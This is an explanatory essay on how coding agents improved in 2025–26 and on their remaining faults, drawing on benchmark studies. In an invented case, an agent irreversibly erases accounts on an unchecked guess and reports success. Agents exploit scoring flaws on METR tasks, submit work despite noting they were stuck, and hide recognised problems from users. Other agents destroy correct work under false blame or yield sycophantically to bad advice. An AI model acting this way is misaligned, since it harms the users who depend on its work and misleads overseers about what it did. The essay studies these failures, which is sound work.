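The last column doesn't show a sudden change in programming. The gain in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* is a drop from about 23 failures in every 100 problems to about 19. OpenAI let Codex-Max think for longer than the model it was compared with, which may account for some of the difference.

A broader measure gives much the same result. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives that model 152 points on an index that combines many tests, compared with 148 for Anthropic's September model and 153 for Gemini 3. An OpenAI model from 7 October, before Karpathy's interview came out, scored 151.

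Commentators name different OpenAI models when describing the improvement. Willison (2026) wrote in January of "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November", and *November Inflection* (2026), an entry on Martin Fowler's website, named the same two models in May. But GPT-5.2 was released in December. In September, Willison named GPT-5.1 instead, in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*. The error is minor, but it shows that people remember those weeks imprecisely.

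### What programmers noticed

Before Opus 4.5, Willison didn't use Claude Code as his everyday tool, because he had to correct it so often that it didn't clearly save him time. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), he calls Opus 4.5 the first model he had used with Claude Code "where the default result was generally the right thing". The November models made Codex reliable for many of his tasks too.

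He didn't announce a turning point on the day of the release. He titled his post about it *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025), and later said that the change took a little while to become clear.

Max Woolf's account is more interesting because he started out as a sceptic. He gave agents increasingly hard projects, beginning with simple programs that collected information about YouTube videos. By February he was using agents to rebuild scikit-learn, a standard Python machine learning library, in Rust. In a passage quoted by Willison, Woolf says he kept trying to break the models with tasks that would have taken him months, and they kept doing them correctly. He called Opus 4.5 and its successors "an order of magnitude better" than models from a few months earlier, and complained that he couldn't say so in public without sounding like a booster.

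Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, gave a similar account in the *New York Times*. He wrote that Claude Code had been useful but "halting and clumsy" until it suddenly got much better in November. He rebuilt his messy personal website with it and estimated that he would have paid someone $25,000 to do the work. He also cleaned up a large data set for a friend, a job for which he would once have charged $350,000. That price covers a whole team, including a product manager and a designer, so it overstates what the work was worth to Ford, who was doing it for fun.

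The entry on Fowler's website also cites the programmer Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades. It uses Willison's description of the inflection point, so it isn't fully independent of his account.

These people worked on different projects, and their accounts are good evidence that agents became much more useful to them, but weaker evidence of how much the models had improved. Woolf's "order of magnitude" would be a precise figure only if he had counted how often the old and new models failed at the same jobs.

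### How a small gain can cross a threshold

Willison's explanation is that models sometimes get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". The 50-step job used earlier to illustrate Karpathy's threshold shows how this could happen. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins a job of n steps, then:

chance of finishing the job = pⁿ

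| Steps in the job | 98% reliable per step | 99.5% reliable per step |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 8% |

People could give different but accurate accounts of the same release, depending on the length of the jobs they give an agent. Someone who only gives it five-step jobs would find the better agent slightly nicer to use. Someone with 50-step jobs would go from usually redoing the work to usually keeping it, and someone with 500-step jobs would still think agents were useless.

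The formula assumes that one mistake doesn't change the chance of another. Real mistakes cluster, because a model that misunderstands a codebase will keep going wrong in it. Suppose the 98% is an average over jobs where the agent never errs and an equal number where it gets each step right 96% of the time. It then finishes about 56% of the 50-step jobs, rather than the 36% the formula predicts. If its error rate on the difficult half falls from 4% to 1%, so that the average rises to 99.5%, it finishes 80%. The improvement is still large, but less steep than the formula predicts.

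Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that is 98% reliable per step but corrects three quarters of its errors leaves one bad step in 200, so it does as well as the agent that gets 99.5% right the first time. This matters for explaining the winter of 2025 because an agent can cross the threshold by making fewer mistakes, but a programmer can also get the same model across by giving it good tests that help it find its mistakes.

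### METR's measurements of task length

METR, the research group whose estimates Wiblin examined, measures something close to the length of job an agent can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them, though it has to estimate some of the times. An agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

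A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs for a task, and the agent usually finishes much faster. The people being timed are new to the code, so a programmer who knew the project would probably need less time.

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced some of its tasks, added longer ones and recalculated the horizons of several models. The estimates from before and after the change are:

| Model | Release (2025) | Horizon on old tasks, minutes | Horizon on new tasks, minutes |
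|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | August | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 122 | not re-estimated |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 173 | not re-estimated |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 289 | 320 |

On the new tasks, the horizon grew by half in the roughly 110 days between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, less than the 80% or so expected from METR's trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days. On the old tasks, it slightly more than doubled, which was more than the roughly 60% growth expected from the older trend of a doubling every 165 days. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon on the new tasks runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which is consistent with either a fairly large jump or no jump at all.

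A programmer who used only Claude would have seen a bigger change. On the old tasks, Anthropic's best horizon rose from 122 to 289 minutes in eight weeks, a factor of 2.4. When METR ran the same tasks on different testing software, it rose from 164 to 270 minutes, a factor of only 1.6, which is still faster than the trend. Karpathy, Willison and Ford all wrote mainly about Claude Code, which may be one reason the change seemed so abrupt to them.

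Progress did speed up, but the change seems to have come before the end of 2025. METR's doubling time is 196 days measured since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress, including METR's, and checked how well each curve predicted later results not used in the fitting. Three of the measures were best described by two straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. They arrived in 2024, so this finding supports Wiblin's view that the fast trend began more than a year before Karpathy changed how he worked.

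The fourth measure, a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because AI companies had not focused their training on such conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models to compare against. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, some of the progress that programmers noticed depended on letting the model use tools and try again, as coding agents do.

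Coding agents may have improved more in February 2026 than in November 2025. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours in METR's data, more than twice that of Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier. By October, METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 had barely changed, at about 129 days.

That stability is weak evidence about the rest of 2026, because the tests had become too easy. METR has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it has no time horizons for several later models. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on the longest tasks as illegitimate, for instance because an agent had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

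### A faster pace at Anthropic

The best evidence of a change in late 2025 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test results, computing power, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

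Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. The scores may understate the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

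If Anthropic's pace doubled at the start of November, then by the end of December it would have made four months' progress at the old rate in two months. That is a useful gain and could well carry an agent over a threshold, but it is not a sudden jump, and it can't by itself explain how agents went from "basically didn't work" to working.

METR's rough guess is that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. So Claude speeding up its own development probably wasn't the main cause of the winter's improvement.

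Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But METR took no payment from the company and was free to publish its main conclusions, so its assessment is much better evidence than Anthropic's word alone.

Customers' spending also grew faster, but this is weaker evidence of an abrupt improvement than it seems. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of eight times a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, and Anthropic's rising share of the total would increase the combined growth rate even if neither company sped up. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5 times a year,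 while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1 times in the first year and 4.9 times in the second.

### Prices, harnesses, holidays and practice

When Anthropic released the new Opus model on 24 November, it also cut the price of Opus to $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and removed the special limits on subscribers' use of Opus. Willison called the new price "a big relief". Some programmers had probably been using the cheaper Sonnet until then, so they got a model that was both newer and larger.

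Plan mode improved too. Claude now asked clarifying questions before writing a plan that the user could edit. By the arithmetic above, catching a wrong assumption before the first step could keep a whole job from failing, even if the model was no more reliable at writing code.

OpenAI trained Codex-Max to continue jobs that outgrew its context. The model prunes the history of its work but keeps the important parts, a process OpenAI calls compaction. The company had seen it work on single tasks for more than 24 hours. A change like this could make long jobs possible quite suddenly while hardly affecting short ones. Compaction wasn't entirely new, however, since Claude Code already summarised earlier work when it ran out of context.

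Better harnesses can't explain all of the improvement, because Claude Code had been available since February 2025 and Willison still hadn't found it reliable. METR also ran its new tasks on three older models in two different testing systems and got nearly the same time horizons, such as 116 and 119 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Neither system was Claude Code or Codex, though, and the companies' own harnesses may matter more. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), Willison says OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 rewarding their models for code that passed automatic checks, especially when the models worked inside Codex and Claude Code. If so, it makes little sense to divide the improvement between model and harness, since the companies trained the models to work in those harnesses.

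Programmers who had been too busy to try the new models had two free weeks over the holidays, which helps explain why so many of them reported the same thing in January. The free time also made some of them overexcited. Willison built a version of JavaScript that ran inside Python, and later described it as "buggy, slow, insecure" and something nobody needed. He has quietly retired quite a few other projects from that break.

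But programmers also had a Christmas break in 2024, and it didn't lead to a comparable wave of them converting to coding agents. The improvement was probably real, with free time mainly affecting when people noticed it.

Practice is harder to rule out. Karpathy blamed a "skill issue" on 26 December, and people get better at using a tool over two weeks. If practice were the main cause, an experienced user could do nearly as well with the September 2025 models. Woolf's and Willison's accounts suggest that the models also mattered, since both had used earlier ones and noticed the difference when new ones came out. Still, someone who has since learned to supply good tests would probably get more from the September models than Karpathy did at the time.

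### More thresholds in 2026

Willison now counts three inflection points in twelve months, the first in November 2025. The second came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which was available for three days before US export controls forced it off the market until 1 July. He found that it could solve his problem by brute force if he gave it a goal and the right tools. When he asked for help with a display fault in a web browser, it built a screenshot tool and a small server to collect error messages. He later gave two newer Claude models five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres.

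The third, in September and October, involved 3D modelling and games. In August, Fable 5 had built Willison a game about a raccoon heist that looked good but played badly. An OpenAI model made a better version, but it became dull after 90 seconds. In a talk in September, Willison reassured his audience that people were still needed to make games fun. He then told Opus 5.5 to make his strategy game "a LOT more fun", and the model did so after 12 hours of playtesting and adjusting it.

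One would expect a series of thresholds like this if models improved steadily and different jobs required different levels of reliability. In the table of steps, an agent that is 99.5% reliable on each step finishes most 50-step jobs but fails 92% of 500-step jobs. It would need 99.95% reliability to finish 78% of the 500-step jobs, and the people who do that work would then report a sudden breakthrough of their own.

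Willison chose his three points in hindsight, based on his own projects, so another programmer might list different ones. He hasn't decided whether to add Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, as a fourth. In three weeks of using it, he worked through problems he had put off for several years.

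## Do agents still guess when they should ask?

In January, Karpathy listed wrong assumptions as the most common fault of coding agents. He wrote that the models make them and "just run along with them without checking". Experiments from 2026 largely support this for the agents of that winter and spring. The newest models ask many more of the right questions, at least when they are told that someone can answer. They may not have improved as much at disagreeing with their users.

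Karpathy named seven related faults:

- Making wrong assumptions means filling a gap in the request with a bad guess and building on it.
- Failing to manage confusion means noticing that something doesn't fit and carrying on regardless.
- Failing to seek clarification means not asking a question that only the user can answer.
- Failing to surface inconsistencies means not telling the user that two instructions conflict, or that an instruction conflicts with the code.
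- Failing to present trade-offs means choosing one option without mentioning that others have different advantages.
- Failing to push back means carrying out a request despite good reason to think it is a mistake.
- Sycophancy means agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth.

The faults overlap, since an agent that doesn't ask will usually have to assume something.

### One request, two agents

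Take another invented case. A company runs a service for booking meeting rooms, with 40,000 customer accounts, and a manager tells a coding agent to "delete inactive users". The manager hasn't specified how long someone must stay away to count as inactive, or whether to erase the accounts or only disable them. An agent that guesses might do this:

1. It finds a column with the date of each user's last login, and decides that anyone who has been away for 90 days is inactive.
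2. It notices that 6,000 accounts have no date, and assumes that these people have never logged in.
3. It writes a script and some tests. A test user who last logged in 100 days ago disappears, and one who logged in yesterday stays. The tests pass because they rest on the same assumptions as the script.
4. It runs the script, erases 11,000 accounts and reports success.

The 6,000 people turn out to be customers who use the phone app, which another team maintains and which doesn't record logins. On Monday morning they can't open their bookings. Somebody has to restore the accounts from a backup and work out which bookings have changed since.

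An agent that asks would read the same data but stop at the second step. It would report the 6,000 missing dates and ask whether those users are really inactive. It would also ask whether to erase or disable the accounts, since erasing them destroys the booking history. The manager, who knows about the app, would reply in a few minutes. The agent wouldn't ask where to find the login dates, because it can look that up.

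Questions have a cost too, since the manager has to stop and answer them. If p is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, C is the cost of correcting a wrong guess, and q is the cost of answering the question, then asking is worthwhile when:

p × C > q

Suppose an answer takes three minutes:

| When someone discovers the wrong guess | Cost of correcting it | Asking is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong guess is above |
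|---|---:|---:|
| In a plan, before any code exists | 5 minutes | 60% |
| In code review | 1 hour | 5% |
| After the script has erased the accounts | 16 hours | 0.3% |

A good agent would ask few questions about things that are easy to change, and many more before doing something irreversible. Researchers score an agent's questions on recall, the share of the necessary questions that it asks, and precision, the share of its questions that were necessary. Most people would rather do a job themselves than answer 50 questions to fill four gaps, which is a precision of 8%.

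### What a missing detail costs

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues documented this problem in *Ambig-SWE* (2025), before Karpathy's notes. They had a model shorten the descriptions of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and gave the full versions to a simulated user whom the agents could question. By default, the agents didn't ask. When the researchers required them to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 89% of its performance with the full descriptions.

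A more realistic test appeared in October 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, adapted 100 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent questioned a simulated client for as long as it liked, then built the software without further help. For two models, the researchers also tried the jobs without any questions and with all of the requirements provided:

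| Model | Jobs completed without asking | After asking | With all requirements provided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking recovered 62% of the performance Luna lost when requirements were missing, and 52% of what GLM lost. But even with every requirement, Luna failed exactly a quarter of the jobs and GLM failed more than a quarter, so guessing explains only some of the failures.

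The researchers also quizzed the agents on what the client wanted. Depending on the model, an agent's code met a requirement 86% to 91% of the time when the agent explained that requirement correctly, and 34% to 68% of the time when it explained it wrongly. In a few cases the client had explained everything and the agent still got it wrong. The instructions told the agents to clarify important details, so this experiment measures how well they ask, not whether they would ask without being told to.

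Researchers often create vague requests by altering clear ones. In *ClarEval* (2026), for example, a model leaves something out, removes a constraint or replaces exact wording with something vague. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally vague requests contain more code snippets, error messages and links than their artificial ones did. An agent can learn a lot from an error message, so tests that use artificial requests may exaggerate how badly agents cope with real users.

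### Do agents notice the gap?

In April 2026, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents know when they need help. They put several gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor racing database but doesn't define "quick". Another asks about schools in northern California and then names schools in southern California. The researchers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or by a lucky guess. Each agent had a tool for questioning a simulated person and three attempts at every task. The results for the programming tasks were:

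| Model | Tasks completed with all details | Tasks completed when it had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |

The completion rates make the agents look worse at asking than they were, because an agent that misses a single gap fails the task. If an agent asks about each gap 35% of the time and a task has three or four gaps, it will ask about all of them only about 2.5% of the time, or at least once in three attempts about 7% of the time. The share of gaps an agent asks about is a fairer measure, but a third is still poor. Opus 4.6 also asked many useless questions, with a precision of 26%.

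The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and went ahead on a wrong belief. Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but in 45% of what the researchers classed as its alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. That is very close to what Karpathy meant by not managing confusion.

GPT-5.5, a later model, also asked too few questions. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave it short programming problems with details missing, using a low reasoning setting. It asked only 15% of the necessary questions, although 59% of the questions it did ask were necessary.

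Many users don't wait for questions and correct the agent as it works. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a simulated user who did this, modelled on terse, fussy senior developers in recorded coding sessions. The simulated user started with a vague request, inspected the code and revealed its requirements a few at a time. Opus 4.8 completed 27% of the tasks this way and 51% when given the full description at the start. GPT-5.5 fell from 48% to 25%.

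The researchers had a model label the causes of 287 failures. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up only about 14% of the labels, while coding mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third. That seems to conflict with Karpathy's ranking, but the simulated user had many chances to correct a wrong assumption before the task ended. Karpathy was in that user's position, so he would have seen the wrong assumptions he corrected. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a set of 109 tasks rebuilt from real sessions, stronger agents generally needed fewer corrections.

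### Bad advice and false blame

People often ask for help with the solution they have in mind instead of the problem they want to solve. The manager may want inactive users deleted because the login page is slow, when the real cause is a badly designed database query. A good agent would point this out before it deleted anything.

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this by adding a plausible but wrong suggestion to existing tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 90% to 75.5%, and GPT-5.5's from 80.5% to 64%. The agents were free to ignore the suggestion and could run tests to check it. Even when the researchers ordered agents always to follow the bad advice, the agents solved 50% to 61% of the problems, because they corrected their work after tests failed.

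Agents that followed bad advice had usually accepted it without examining it. Occasionally they had doubts but complied anyway. One reasoned, "I have to follow this instruction, even if I have reservations". In a simulated customer service job, three Gemini models recognised the problem in their private reasoning about 92% of the time, but didn't mention it to the customer in roughly a quarter to a third of those cases.

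Falsely blaming an agent's work can do more damage than giving the agent bad advice. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when someone wrongly tells them that their finished work caused a fault. In one task, an infrastructure manager blames an approved security certificate. The agent has no replacement, and removing the certificate would cut off secure access to the website. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged all this but still removed the certificate.

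The agents couldn't check whether the accusations were true, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Running in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2%. The worst of the 14 models did so in 60%. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke this mistake, so it presumably happens much less often in ordinary work. But the large differences between models suggest that it is avoidable.

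Agents also find it hard to tell a user that a job is finished. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked Codex and Claude Code to refactor 60 programs, or tidy the code without changing what it does. They made the request ten times per program with each of five models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first round, but the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 rounds. This is weaker evidence of a fault, since someone who keeps asking for changes presumably wants some. When the agents did stop, they usually refused the request outright, which shows that they were able to refuse.

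### Why agents guess

Trinh and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most coding tests give the agent a complete description and mark only the final code, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores the same as one that asked. Training that marks only the final code may also have taught models to guess. This is conjecture, because AI companies publish little about what they reward, but it is reasonable. If finishing a task earns a reward and asking a question earns nothing, training gives a model no incentive to ask.

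The researchers also trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, with rewards for asking useful questions. Over 120 tasks, it received 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it received a further reward for the share of gaps it had found. The model became better at asking and completed more tasks that it had not seen before. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about programming, and vice versa. So rewards can teach a model to ask, but this doesn't prove that other models guess because they lack such rewards.

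The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer agreeable replies. AI companies ask people to rate a model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and use those predictions to reward the first model. The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes how this can teach a model to treat agreement and satisfaction as the same thing. Wu and colleagues cite several earlier studies that support this explanation for chatbots. It probably applies to coding agents too, since they run on the same kind of model, but the experiments with bad advice and false blame measured only what agents do, not why they do it.

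Models may also guess more on familiar kinds of tasks. Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks but only 35% in programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues suspect that models have learned so many standard programming solutions that they use one without detecting a gap. If so, that would also explain why models kept trying to put PyTorch's standard container into nanochat, though nobody has isolated this cause either.

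### Plan mode, and a lighter version

In plan mode, the manager might have seen the line "Delete every account with no login in the last 90 days, including accounts with no login date" and objected in time. This can work even if the agent doesn't realise it is guessing, provided the plan includes the guess and the manager reads it carefully.

The agents in the experiment with the fussy simulated user had to save a plan before they began, though they didn't use plan mode itself. Raghavendra and colleagues found that some models' first plans covered more than 80% of the user's goals, even though the request was vague. Most models' first attempts at the code covered fewer goals than their plans, partly because the grading model graded plans more leniently.

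The details that plans leave out may be the ones that matter. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what agents worked out before coding with what they needed to know. Averaged over six models, Claude Code covered 80% of the information about where to make a change and 65% of the information about how to make it, but only 42% of the constraints and necessary checks. The 6,000 missing login dates would belong in that last group, so a manager could approve a sensible-looking plan that didn't mention them.

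Karpathy didn't explain why he also wanted a lighter, inline version. One likely reason is that a plan for a ten-line change can take as long to read as the change. Another is that some gaps appear only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks but no access to the databases, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. Plan mode lets an agent read the code first, so it should do better, but reading won't reveal everything that running the code would.

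Human clients also remember some requirements late. In the Upwork conversations behind the freelance test, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. That is a good reason to plan at the start, but almost a third came up later.

An inline version could stop at a single decision, put its assumption in one sentence and wait for a yes or no. Claude Code already has a tool for asking the user questions, but Trinh and colleagues write that agents rarely use such tools at the right time. The hard part is deciding which questions deserve an interruption, and Fang and colleagues have a neat way of doing it:

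1. The model lists possible questions and drops any that are irrelevant or that the request already answers.
2. For each remaining question, it imagines two plausible answers and writes three programs for each.
3. It runs all six programs on the same inputs. If the two answers reliably lead to different results, it keeps the question.
4. It asks the questions one at a time, and drops any that an earlier answer has settled.

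For the booking service, limits of 90 and 180 days would select different accounts, so the agent would ask. With this method, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the necessary questions instead of 15%, and half of its questions were necessary. The researchers have released a Claude Code plug-in based on it. Six programs per question take a lot of computing but none of the user's attention. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that extra questions can also hurt the agent by filling its context with irrelevant answers.

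Instruction files take even less effort, though Karpathy's own simple instructions didn't fix the problem. In the DeepMind experiment, a general warning about bad advice removed the harm to Gemini 3.7 Flash on a set of terminal tasks, but on SWE-bench Verified it only reduced the relative drop from 10.5% to 9.3%. A more specific rule worked much better against false blame. Mao and colleagues told agents to produce new evidence that anyone could check before undoing verified work, and the share of runs with damage fell from 42% to 13% for the two models they tried. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but it makes sense that "don't delete this without evidence" is easier to follow than "be critical".

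### From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it said testers thought the model "handles ambiguity and reasons about tradeoffs without hand-holding". Willison quoted this a year later and added, "This held up." But Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, missed about two thirds of the gaps in the programming tasks. Opus 4.5 was also Anthropic's newest model when Karpathy made his complaints.

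Both judgements can be right, because a model can handle ambiguity by guessing well. Willison was describing his everyday coding problems, where the most common interpretation is usually correct. Trinh and colleagues deliberately excluded gaps that could be filled this way. Opus 4.5 probably guessed better than earlier models without being much better at recognising when it should ask.

Models have improved a great deal since then. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* keeps a public ranking for the same 300 tasks, which in early December 2026 included these scores:

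| Model | Score |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |

The score appears to be the percentage of tasks that a model completed in at least one of three attempts. Opus 4.6 does better here than in the April paper, so these scores can be compared only with one another. Even so, doubling in well under a year is a big improvement. Better coding can't explain most of it, because Opus 4.6 could already complete most of the tasks when it had all the details. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so some companies may have trained their models on them or on similar ones.

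Agents are still much worse at asking than at coding. According to Scale Labs, Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a separate set of demanding programming tasks, but scores 57 when it has to find the gaps itself. On the Upwork jobs, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions about what the client wanted and completed 67% of the jobs, the best result of the nine models. The instructions in both experiments encouraged the agents to ask, but a hurried user may not do that. The experiments on bad advice and false blame used slightly older models, so they don't show whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra is better at resisting such pressure.

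Willison has found that Fable 5.2's taste "almost exactly matches my own". A model that shares its user's taste will often guess what the user would have answered. But shared taste wouldn't have saved the 6,000 accounts, because the agent needed a fact about another team's app.

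## Do agents still write bloated code and change what they should leave alone?

Karpathy's other complaints in January were about the code itself. Coding agents still submit a lot of code that a project's maintainers would turn down, and when they build on their own work, the code usually gets worse with each addition. The newest models repeat code much less than last winter's models did. It is harder to tell whether they have stopped making unrelated changes, because the main benchmark that checks for such changes doesn't publish a separate score for them.

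In the passage copied into the thread that bigwheels started, Karpathy says that agents "overcomplicate code and APIs" (the functions through which other code uses a program), "bloat abstractions" (general-purpose layers that hide details) and leave unused code behind. He describes an agent writing more than 1,000 lines of inefficient, brittle code, then immediately cutting it to 100 when he asked, "umm couldn't you just do this instead?" He says agents also sometimes change or delete comments and code that they don't understand well enough, even when these are unrelated to the task.

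The user shawabawa3 replied in the thread that code quality had improved, because agents did all sorts of tidying that shawabawa3 hadn't thought of or couldn't be bothered with.

### Twenty lines for a two-line rule

Take an invented online shop that charges 5 euros for delivery, and nothing if the order comes to 50 euros or more. An agent might write this:

```python
class DeliveryRule:
    pass

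class FreeDelivery(DeliveryRule):
    def cost(self):
        return 0

class PaidDelivery(DeliveryRule):
    def cost(self):
        return 5

class DeliveryRuleFactory:
    def create(self, total):
        if total >= 50:
            return FreeDelivery()
        return PaidDelivery()

def flat_delivery_cost():
    return 5

def delivery_cost(total):
    try:
        return DeliveryRuleFactory().create(total).cost()
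    except Exception:
        return 5
```

The programmer asks whether it couldn't be simpler, and the agent replies with this:

```python
def delivery_cost(total):
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 5
```

The long version uses four classes where a single condition would do. They might be useful if the shop had a dozen delivery rules, but nobody asked for that many. The function `flat_delivery_cost` is dead code from when every customer paid for delivery. The last two lines return 5 whenever something goes wrong, so if a fault elsewhere loses an order's total, the customer is charged 5 euros and the fault goes unreported. The short version would stop with an error.

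If the tests use orders of 30, 50 and 80 euros, both versions return 5, 0 and 0, so both pass regardless of length.

The long version causes problems later, for example when the shop raises the charge to 6 euros. The charge appears in three places instead of one, and an agent that updates only `PaidDelivery` will pass the updated tests. Deleted comments are even harder to catch with tests, because the computer ignores comments. If a comment had explained that a contract with the delivery company fixes the limit at 50 euros, an agent could delete the comment and every test would still pass.

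Karpathy's anecdote suggests that the agent could write the short version but didn't by default. Agents can't always simplify code when asked, and no model could simplify MicroGPT to his satisfaction. But when Jiang and colleagues repeatedly asked agents to tidy programs, nearly all of the improvement came in the first round, so asking once is probably worthwhile. The programmer has to suspect that a simpler version exists, which is easy with delivery charges and much harder with 1,000 lines in an unfamiliar language.

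### How the mess builds up

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents have to build on their own earlier code. "Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output in large amounts. The benchmark has 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages, with three to eight stages per problem. An agent writes a program for the first stage and extends it at every later one. The instructions describe only what the program should do for its user, so the agent has to choose the internal design. At each stage, the agent gets the new instructions and its existing code, but no record of its earlier reasoning and none of the tests.

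One of the problems is a tool for searching code:

1. The tool searches Python files for exact text and simple patterns.
2. It also has to search JavaScript and C++.
3. It has to find code by its structure.
4. It has to make automatic corrections.
5. It has to support Go, Rust and Java too.

An agent that scatters rules about Python throughout its first version will have to rework them at the second stage and again at the fifth. A good programmer would probably put all language-specific code in one place as soon as the second language came up, but agents tended to put the new logic into existing functions. On another problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven options, each with its own pair of nearly identical branches. The easiest way to add an eighth option to such a function is to copy the pattern again.

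The researchers scored the code in two ways. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. "Structural erosion" indicates how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. For each function, they calculated:

mass = C × √L

L is the number of lines, and C is the number of independent routes through the function, which goes up with each "if" or loop. Erosion is the total mass of functions with C above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions.

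Suppose a program has one function with 20 routes and 100 lines, and ten functions with 3 routes and 9 lines each. The big function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. The small ones have a mass of 3 × √9 = 9 each, or 90 together. Erosion is 200 / 290, or 69%. If a programmer split the big function into small ones like the others, erosion would drop to zero and the program would work as before.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with at least ten routes rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Most of the added verbosity came from copying, since duplicated code nearly doubled while the wasteful patterns hardly became more common.

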